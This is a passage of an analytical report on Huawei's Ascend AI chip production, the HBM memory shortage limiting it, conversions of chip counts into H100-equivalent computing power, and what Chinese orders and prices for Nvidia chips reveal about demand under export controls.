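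CXMT has moved more slowly than people hoped. By October 2025 it had reportedly delivered samples of HBM3, an older generation of the memory, to Huawei, with mass production due in 2026 (DIGITIMES, *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*). At the end of August 2026, The Information reported that CXMT was making the newer HBM3E in small quantities (Reuters, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*, 2026). Two months later, sources said CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E before the end of the year, even though only 20% to 30% of the chips met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix (Reuters, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships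 HBM*, 2026).

If CXMT could match SK Hynix's yield, it would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as many usable chips from the same wafers, so better yields could add as much memory as a large factory expansion. But the memory dies must still be thinned, stacked and connected, and Tom's Hardware expected that this assembly stage could hold back Chinese HBM even after the dies were good enough.

The memory shortage is already raising prices. Reuters found that Chinese chipmakers have turned to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller firms have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Reuters's sources also said that Chinese AI chipmakers had struggled to get enough advanced memory to raise output, which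 was why CXMT was going ahead despite such poor yields. Together, these reports are stronger evidence for a memory limit than SMIC's full order book is for a shortage of logic dies, although both shortages can exist at once.

Huawei's workaround is the 950PR, which Epoch AI believes uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large amounts by early 2026. Part of the evidence is a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei presents the memory as its own type of HBM. The 950PR reads its memory half as fast as the 910C does. Huawei intends the chip for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's request before it starts to answer, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. Huawei keeps its scarce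 fast memory for the 950DT.

### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Epoch AI built its estimate for 2026 by adding up the memory from each source and asking which chip could use it.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
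| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |
| Total | 1,500,000 | |

Half of the total depends on the slower memory. Another third depends on foreign HBM, and domestic HBM supports just 16%.

The 910C estimate depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stockpiled memory stacks, or 10.4 million. It subtracts 7.6 million for 300,000 910Bs, which have four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, including the packages that failed. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, or 280,000 after packaging losses. To get the other 150,000, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile to make these chips in 2026.

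Epoch AI estimated the smuggling by treating above-normal revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of restricted HBM and converting that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had reported the year before that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal and that this smuggling route had probably closed. About 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on the smuggling estimate, 150,000 of them 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs.

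The 240,000 950DTs with domestic memory now look like the most doubtful part of the estimate. At four stacks per chip, they would need close to a million working stacks of HBM, and in late November no Chinese maker was producing it in volume. A 950DT built with CXMT's HBM3E might also miss its rated memory speed of 4 trillion bytes a second, which requires about 1 trillion from each stack. SK Hynix's HBM3 delivers roughly 0.8 trillion and its HBM3E about 1.2 trillion, and one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to the HBM3 in testing. CXMT may have been supplying Huawei with another type of HBM that Reuters' sources did not discuss, and Downing notes that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. If no domestic memory arrived in 2026, the total would drop to about 1.26 million.

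The largest line, the 750,000 950PRs, is a company target. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported it in March, citing two insiders who said that mass production would start in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. With an eight-month cycle, wafers started in April would become chips only in December, so SMIC must have started many of the wafers for these chips in 2025.

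Epoch AI supports its estimate with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's own total also comes from a Huawei plan. Revenue provides a rougher but more independent check. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it had already received. Revenue of $7.5 billion from about 800,000 chips is roughly $9,400 a chip. At that average, $12 billion would buy 1.28 million chips, or 1.07 million if prices were 20% higher. Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud business, and the 950PR may be cheaper than the average 2025 chip, so 1.5 million is still possible, though at the high end.

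IDC counted 572,000 Huawei units in the first half of 2026, which leaves about 930,000 for the second half, an increase of over 60%. The timing of the 950PR makes a strong second half likely, but whether it was that strong won't be clear until the full-year counts are published.

### Why the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 disagree

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" chips (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, and added that the low figure was no reason for complacency (Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025)). The table compares his estimate with the later ones.

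| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | | Production capacity |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plans, including dies in stock |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 chips | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | For 2025, shipments from all sources; for 2026, what domestic HBM allows |
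| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | | 1.5 million chips | Shipments that Huawei expected |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | Production, modelled from memory supply |

For 2025, the higher figures were right about how many chips reached customers, which IDC later counted as 812,000. Kessler's number was a quarter of that, partly because he was describing production capacity, which doesn't include the chips Huawei was shipping with dies and memory it had bought abroad a year earlier.

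The stockpile does not settle the whole disagreement. Patel and colleagues believed that SMIC alone made enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, and they called the reported figure of 200,000 significantly wrong. If they were right, the American government badly underestimated SMIC. The 200,000 that Kessler gave Congress may instead have covered only one model sold to outside buyers, though he did not say so in his testimony. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, apart from about 100,000 that it reserved for its own cloud unit and perhaps for state projects.

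Bloomberg's figures for 2025 also fit poorly with the SemiAnalysis count. They imply a similar number of chips but almost half a million fewer dies, and the number of dies matters more for computing power. Bloomberg's figure of about 300,000 910Cs accounts for 600,000 of the million dies. If the other 400,000 went into single-die chips, Huawei had some 700,000 chips, close to the SemiAnalysis total of 805,000. But that total includes 653,000 910Cs, which alone would take 1.3 million dies.

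Confusing dies with chips is a bigger problem in the figures for 2026. Bloomberg's 1.6 million counts dies, so it doesn't confirm Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, for a total of 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 chips. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips contain 3 million logic dies. Epoch AI therefore expects more than twice as many chips as Huawei planned in September 2025.

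In September 2025, Huawei planned for the 910C, which needs HBM, to make up most of its 2026 production. By March 2026, it was planning to make 750,000 of the 950PR, which does not need HBM. Patel and colleagues had warned that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They mentioned slower memory as an alternative, but dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models and for large-scale inference. Huawei's change of plan also explains most of the difference between their warning and the later estimates.

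Their forecast of domestic HBM held up much better. They expected 2 million stacks from CXMT, which at 16 gigabytes each would hold about 32 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs, at 96 gigabytes each, would use about 29 million if a fifth of the packages were lost. The late-2026 news from CXMT suggests that both figures were, if anything, too high. Huawei exceeded the forecast by finding other memory, some of which is slow enough to limit what the chips can be used for.

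Huawei was short of memory in 2026, so any orders it gained that year because China was denied Nvidia chips probably added more to its backlog than to its output. Supporters of sales can point out that CXMT is willing to start production with most of its chips unusable because customers are desperate, and that manufacturers improve their yields through production. But CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and the shortage driving it comes largely from Washington's separate controls on HBM, which could stay in place even if Nvidia were free to sell.

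### Output to 2030 if memory remains the limit

Epoch AI has also projected how many chips Huawei could make with only domestic HBM, once the foreign stock runs out. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

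The wafer figures are for the end of each year, when capacity is highest, and Epoch AI assumes an HBM wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Accounting for both cuts its estimate of domestically supported output in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

On these assumptions, Huawei reaches about 1 million H100-equivalents a year in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's projected output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip that year to be the Ascend 960, which should be worth about one H100, so this means roughly a million chips. Domestic HBM would then support fewer chips than Huawei is making in 2026 with HBM from all sources combined. Huawei could add chips with slower memory, but its published plans to 2029 do not include any.

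Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic projection for 2030 assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, eighteen times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 3 to 4.5 million chips if each is about four times as powerful as an H100, as the projection assumes. Huawei's output would increase greatly but would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia might produce in 2028.

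Smuggling HBM on a huge scale would help Huawei sooner. In one scenario, Huawei spends over $40 billion to smuggle in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, and its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

The projections could be too high, because they assume that CXMT expands on schedule and its first year of HBM has not gone to schedule. They could also be too low. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now plans to launch its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027. That is three quarters earlier than previously planned, which may mean that Huawei expects fast memory sooner than outsiders do. But an earlier launch does not create more HBM, and may only move the same stacks from one model to the next.

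Memory may also stop being the limit on production before 2030. Huawei could pair each gigabyte of HBM with more logic to get more computing power from it, but each chip would then use more of SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI acknowledges that logic dies or packaging could then run short before memory does, in which case its figures for domestic production are upper bounds.

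## Converting chip counts into computing power

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while the US government had licensed 879,868 American chips for China by May. If all the licensed chips were H200s, the two groups would have almost the same total computing power, because an Ascend chip does only about half to three quarters as much arithmetic per second as an H200. Counting units therefore overstates Huawei's relative computing power when the comparison is with Nvidia's better chips, and understates it when the comparison is with Nvidia's small workstation cards.

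### Calculating an H100-equivalent

Chipmakers rate speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations a second. The rating depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. AI developers mostly use formats with 16, 8 or 4 bits, known as FP16, FP8 and FP4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving their length usually doubles the speed. An H100 does 989 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8.

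Epoch AI converts chips by comparing them with the H100 in the same format:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × FP8 speed of each ÷ 1,979

The Ascend 950 has a rated FP8 speed of 1,000 TFLOPS, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI uses FP16 speeds for that chip. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 379 TFLOPS for each of the 910C's two dies, or 758 for the whole chip, which is 0.77 of an H100.

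Nvidia's headline figures often need to be halved before they are compared with Huawei's. Those figures apply when half the numbers in a model are zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip half the work. Nvidia lists 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8 for the H200, whereas SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives 1,979 for "dense" work, where the chip skips nothing. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a recurring source of confusion. Dividing Huawei's dense figure by Nvidia's headline figure puts the Ascend 950 at a quarter of an H200 instead of half.

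### The chips compared

| Chip | 8-bit speed, dense (TFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for reference | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 (whole numbers only) | 0.77 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
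| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B300 | about 4,500 | 2.3 | 288 | 8.0 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | under 600 | under 0.30 | – | under 1.4 |

The figures for the 950's speed and the 950DT's memory come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote by Huawei's Xu (2025). The 950PR's memory figures are also Huawei's, as reported in *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (Tom's Hardware). Most of the Nvidia figures are the company's published specifications.

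The table shows only the limits that American rules impose on the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Chinese firms ordered in bulk in 2026. Nvidia can sell a card to China without a licence only if its total processing performance is below 4,800, which means less than 600 TFLOPS in FP8. Since April 2025 the rules have also limited memory bandwidth to 1.4 trillion bytes a second, but they don't limit memory size.

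Huawei's newer chip, the 950, contains about 40% less logic silicon than the older 910C, and its H100-equivalent rating is about a third lower. But it adds FP4, in which it reaches 2,000 TFLOPS, about the same as an H100 in FP8. H100-equivalents therefore undervalue the 950 for models that work well with 4-bit numbers. They undervalue Nvidia's B300 even more, because it reaches 13,500 TFLOPS in FP4, which raises its lead over the 950 from 4.5 times in FP8 to 6.75 times.

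### How the ranking changes with the task

A chip has to do the arithmetic and also fetch the data for it. To a first approximation, the slower of the two sets the pace:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ speed) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

Take the model from the earlier example, with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, and give it a prompt of 4,000 word fragments. Each fragment needs about two operations per parameter, which makes 560 trillion operations in total. The chip can process the whole prompt together and read the model from memory only once, so arithmetic sets the pace. When the model answers a single user, the chip rereads the model for every fragment, so memory sets the pace. At rated speeds, the results are:

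| Chip | Seconds to read the prompt | Fragments of answer per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.37 | 46 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.56 | 23 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.56 | 57 |
| H20 | 1.89 | 57 |
| H200 | 0.28 | 69 |
| B300 | 0.12 | 114 |

*China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the H20's inference performance. The 950PR reads the prompt more than three times as fast as the H20, but produces the answer at only 40% of the H20's speed. The claim is therefore plausible for work dominated by long prompts, but it can't hold for long answers to a few users.

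Training resembles reading a prompt, because the chip processes large batches of text together. H100-equivalents are therefore a reasonable guide to training. They are a worse guide to producing answers, although arithmetic matters more for that task when a chip serves many users at once. Huawei also compares better on price when memory bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

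Extra memory bandwidth doesn't always make a chip much faster. The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed. NVIDIA advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast on one 70-billion-parameter model, but in that test the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 handled eight. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found that the H200's advantage in inference at full power was just 10%.

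### Huawei's total, Nvidia's total and Chinese demand

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 H100s per chip. This average reflects the mix of models. The 1.07 million 950s, at 0.51 each, contribute about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and the 430,000 910Cs contribute most of the remaining 340,000.

Between 2025 and 2026, Huawei's unit count rises by 86% but its computing power by only about 60%. For 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 653,000 910Cs and about 150,000 older chips, mostly 910Bs, which rate about 0.30 H100-equivalents each. Together they make roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.68 per chip.

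Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026 at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, which is almost four per chip. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Supporters of denying China the chips can fairly cite this ratio to show that Huawei is far from supplying the world.

The 4% ratio doesn't measure how much of Chinese demand Huawei can meet, because most of Nvidia's 23 million go to buyers outside China. A better denominator is what Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them. The requests for 3.4 million licensed chips roughly indicate that demand. If all of those were H200s, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 26% of them. That could be too low, since companies that expect Washington to cut their orders have a reason to request more than they need. It could also be too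 high, because the requests leave out whatever Chinese companies planned to buy from Huawei anyway. Still, the estimate is far above 4% and is more relevant to a dispute about the Chinese market.

News reports in 2026 described 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the batch is worth 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 68% of the computing power Huawei was expected to produce that year. Measured by memory bandwidth, the share is about 75%. The size of the batch is much less certain than the conversion. At the price of $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, Nvidia's licensed sales up to late October would amount to only about 140,000 H200s, or 16% of Huawei's expected output.

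Nvidia led the Chinese market in units in the first half of 2026, but probably not in computing power. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia units and 572,000 from Huawei. If all the Nvidia units were cards just below the no-licence limit, they would add up to about 205,000 H100-equivalents. If a tenth were H200s, the largest share consistent with Nvidia's revenue, the total would be 250,000. Huawei's units come to about 337,000, using its average computing power per unit for 2026. Nvidia would match that only if IDC's count also included about 45,000 smuggled B300s. Eric Xu's claim that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China was therefore probably right in terms of computing power.

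### Rated speed and measured speed

The most detailed public measurements of the 910C come from Huawei. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports results from running the DeepSeek-R1 model on 256 of the 384 chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. Each chip processed 5,655 prompt tokens (word fragments) a second, against 6,288 for an H100 in tests published by others. It generated 1,943 answer tokens a second, against 2,172 for the H100. The 910C therefore reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both stages, although its rated arithmetic speed is only 77% of the H100's.

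That result probably overstates how well the 910C compares with the H100. Huawei's engineers, working with the Chinese firm SiliconFlow, tuned the software for this one system and compared its results with H100 results from a different set-up. They also emphasise output per rated TFLOPS, on which the 910C beats the H100. This measures how much of its rated speed a chip uses, but a buyer who needs a certain amount of work done cares about output per chip.

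DeepSeek's researchers gave a lower estimate, putting the 910C at 60% of an H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that argues for keeping the controls. At 60% to 90% of an H100 each, 430,000 910Cs would be worth between 258,000 and 387,000 H100s. There is no comparable published test for the 950s, which make up most of the 2026 total.

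Software can matter more than any of these differences. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Because Huawei's software is younger than Nvidia's, Epoch AI thinks the real gap is wider than H100-equivalents imply. Errors and crashes also reduce output. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that a machine with 16 Ascend 910s gave correct answers only after several speed-raising features were switched off, and that device faults repeatedly forced restarts.

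It takes about 4,500 Ascend 950s to match the FP8 throughput of 1,000 B300s. If the two chips are equally reliable, the Huawei system will have about 4.5 times as many chip failures.

H100-equivalents also leave out electricity use. A chip's power use doesn't reduce the work it can do unless the data centre runs short of electricity. The chip may then run below its rated speed, which assumes full power. In *AI Application Benchmarking*, an H200 at the lowest power limit tested produced less than a quarter of its output at 700 watts.

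### Huawei's case for linking many weaker chips

Xu acknowledges that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Huawei's answer is to connect more chips so tightly that they work like one computer. In a large training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for results from other chips, and a faster network shortens the wait.

CloudMatrix 384 is the best-documented version. It links 384 910Cs across 16 racks and has a rated FP16 speed of 300,000 TFLOPS, or about 300 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s has about 160 H100-equivalents, so Huawei's linked system has nearly twice the computing power but uses more than five times as many chips. Huawei had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

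Zuo and colleagues' measurements support Huawei's claims about the network. A step in which 256 processors collect partial results from one another took 149 millionths of a second on CloudMatrix, against 360 on a cluster of Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links. But those H800s communicated over an ordinary data-centre network, and Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks would be a harder test. Huawei's network also slowed in the step that sends data out, from 71 to 54 billion bytes a second per processor as the group grew from eight to 256 processors, and the engineers acknowledge this as a bottleneck.

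The planned Atlas 950 is far larger, with 8,192 of the 950DT. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the next Nvidia rack and 56.8 times as many chips, but he counted each Nvidia die separately. Nvidia puts two dies in each package, so the ratio of packaged chips is about 114 to 1. By Huawei's comparison, then, one of the new Nvidia chips would have as much computing power as about 17 Ascends.

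Linking chips together doesn't increase their total computing power. The 8,192 chips in a full Atlas 950 are worth about 4,100 H100-equivalents whether they sit in one system or in a thousand separate servers. Each full system would also use up scarce memory, and Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DT chips for 2026 would be enough for only 39 systems.

Huawei has so far announced smaller systems than it planned. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives a maximum of 1,024 chips for 950-generation systems. The 960 system that Huawei unveiled in September 2026 has 4,096, compared with 15,488 in Xu's 2025 plan. Huawei says new optical parts reduce this system's power use by more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, a fifth of what an H200 can draw, so connecting the chips must take a good deal of power.

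Epoch AI's main doubt about the largest systems is how well distant chips can exchange data. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed simultaneously. Huawei's design for 8,192 chips joins 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system, so data crossing the system has to share connections that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but not how much the network can carry from one half to the other. The design is better suited to models that divide their work among many small "experts", because they send mostly tiny messages, which makes how much data each connection can carry less important.

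Huawei says its new network makes training more efficient. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports the company's claim that a cluster of 100,000 chips can now use 35% of its rated computing power, up from 20%, which would be an improvement of 1.75 times. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports a larger figure of 2.75 times for clusters built from 4,000-chip systems instead of eight-chip servers, but it comes from a Huawei simulation. Huawei also says that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. Even if the new network eliminated all the time spent waiting for communication, a gain of 1.75 times would require communication to have taken 43% of training time, and a gain of 2.75 times would require 64%. The smaller claim is therefore easier to believe, though it still requires the new system to spend almost no time waiting.

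Outside tests may soon help show how much computing power Huawei's chips deliver. Huawei planned to open a cloud service based on Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September 2026 and in other countries on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Customers could then time their own models on the chips and compare the results with those from Nvidia chips.

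## Reading what Chinese companies buy when they can choose

No large Chinese company can choose freely between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. Washington bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, Beijing presses companies to buy Chinese ones, and Huawei cannot meet demand. So outsiders infer the companies' preferences from what they order, what they pay, and how hard they work to get around these limits.

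Orders are the easiest of these to find in the news, but placing one may cost little, and the company may be able to cancel it. A price that someone has paid is better evidence, though prices also rise when supply shrinks, even if preferences haven't changed. Smuggling and renting abroad take effort, and smuggling carries legal risk, so a company that does either probably wants the chips badly. But a company may also rent in Malaysia because it has customers nearby. How strongly any of this is evidence of a preference depends on what else the buyer could have got at the time.

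### The H20 and the RTX 6000D in 2025

Chinese companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Priyanka.G's *Chinese firms place $16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. That nearly matched Nvidia's China sales for its whole previous financial year, which the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* puts at $17.1 billion. At $12,000 each, the orders would come to 1.3 million chips. Most of them probably went unfilled, because Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that included the April restriction and very few afterwards. Companies that expected a ban also had reason to order early.

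The H20's fast memory made it a reasonable choice for generating long answers, whatever buyers thought of Huawei. Huawei shipped just over 300,000 chips of all kinds in the first half of 2025, so it could not have filled orders for 1.3 million.

People interviewed that September gave two reasons for preferring Nvidia. In Reuters' *Chinese tech giants pursue Nvidia AI chips despite Beijing’s warning* (2025), four people who knew about procurement said demand stayed strong because Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough chips. Three others, who worked in engineering at Chinese technology firms, said Nvidia's chips performed better. A larger supply of Ascend chips would remove only the first reason, and the interviews don't show which mattered more. Buyers also liked the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip that would cost twice as much as the H20 and be up to six times as powerful. They remained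 interested despite some official discouragement.

It did not extend to every Nvidia product. Some major firms decided not to order the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia had weakened to meet American rules and which cost around 50,000 yuan. The Standard's *Nvidias new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* reports that buyers thought it expensive for what it did. It looked like poor value next to another Nvidia card, the RTX 5090, which was faster in tests and which unofficial sellers offered for less than half the price despite a US ban on its sale to China.

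Before China's internet regulator stepped in, several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands of the cards, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025), so "avoided" is a little too strong. That demand was real but small next to the H20 orders. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) adds that the firms were hoping Washington would allow a stronger chip, which would be a good reason to wait if they expected it within a few months.

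### Six million RTX Pro 5500s

A year later, the same companies were ordering a very similar card, the RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million by October 2026, at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, describes the card's performance as similar to the RTX 6000D's. At seven yuan to the dollar, it costs about 80,000 yuan, 60% more than the RTX 6000D, which buyers had found too expensive.

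The hardware had hardly improved, but buyers had fewer alternatives. Stan says that hope of stronger Nvidia chips had faded and computing capacity was still scarce. Kwon reports that the old RTX 6000D doubled in price in China after Nvidia discontinued it. Supporters of selling to China can cite the orders as proof that Nvidia could still win much of the Chinese market, while supporters of denial can cite them as a sign that China is badly short of computing power and that Huawei has not filled the gap.

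The total is hard to take literally. These orders are for 6 million of one card, while IDC counted 4 million AI chips of all brands shipped in China in 2025. They would cost about $68 billion, more than the $64 billion forecast for the whole Chinese AI chip market in 2026. The three big companies could probably afford their orders. ByteDance alone was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026), though that budget would also have to cover data centres and other equipment.

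Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* describes orders growing from $35 billion to $70 billion by early November. Most of that increase probably comes from counting more customers. The $35 billion figure covers three companies, while the $70 billion figure roughly matches the 6 million cards that Reuters had already attributed to all Chinese customers.

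### Why scarce chips attract inflated orders

Nvidia told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, one of Reuters' sources said. Another said that it could make no more than 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. A buyer who expects rationing has an obvious response:

order = number needed ÷ share of the order the buyer expects to receive

A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive 10% of its order will ask for a million. If it expects 5%, it will ask for 2 million. When every company does this, total orders grow while Nvidia's output stays the same, so Nvidia fills a smaller percentage of each order and companies have reason to ask for even more next time.

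The effect on the 6 million could be very large:

| Share that buyers expected to receive | Cards they needed | Upper limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 million | 1.8 million |
| 50% | 3 million | 910,000 |
| 10% | 600,000 | 180,000 |
| 5% | 300,000 | 91,000 |

Huawei's expected output for 2026 was about 880,000 H100-equivalents, so it is unclear from the orders whether demand for the card is larger or smaller than a year of Ascend production. How well the orders reflect demand depends largely on whether Nvidia gave its warning before or after the companies ordered, and on whether they had to pay deposits, which would make inflated orders expensive. Some companies may also have ordered the same cards through more than one distributor.

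Orders that companies have to disclose deserve more trust. Kwon reports that Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology told investors on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, worth about $228 million. Tansun warned that delivery could be late or smaller than planned.

Deliveries will be better evidence than orders of what Chinese companies buy. The first commercial shipments were due in the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg's sources expected tens of thousands of cards, or roughly 1% of the orders, to arrive over the next few months. The 5% to 10% figure may refer to a longer period, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. If Nvidia delivered 5% to 10% of 6 million cards, China would receive between 300,000 and 600,000, with at most about a fifth of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

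Orders for Huawei's chips may also overstate demand. ByteDance ordered over 100,000 of the older Ascend 910B in 2024 but had received only 30% of them when Wccftech published *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips*. A customer with that experience would have reason to order more than it needs the next time.

### What unofficial prices add

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B300, cost over 20 million yuan. Both prices come from one person quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne.

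At six million yuan per server, each H200 costs 750,000 yuan, or about $107,000, including its share of the rest of the server. That is more than four times the $25,000 assumed earlier for a licensed H200. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, so a tripling in price in one year is good evidence of a shortage. The shortage is on the mainland, because the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were still awaiting Beijing's approval.

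However, these are asking prices, and part of the increase may have gone to intermediaries for taking more risk. They also reflect what the keenest buyers will pay. A laboratory that urgently needs H200s to train a model may accept 750,000 yuan a chip, while many other companies would happily run their finished models on Ascends if Huawei had any in stock. High prices for old Nvidia chips therefore do not show that buyers would avoid Huawei.

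Huawei's prices have risen much less. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR rose about 20% after demand jumped in April 2026. But a manufacturer can keep its price down and make customers wait, while an unofficial seller can sell to the highest bidder. The resale price of an Ascend 950 would be a fairer comparison.

### Smuggling and renting abroad

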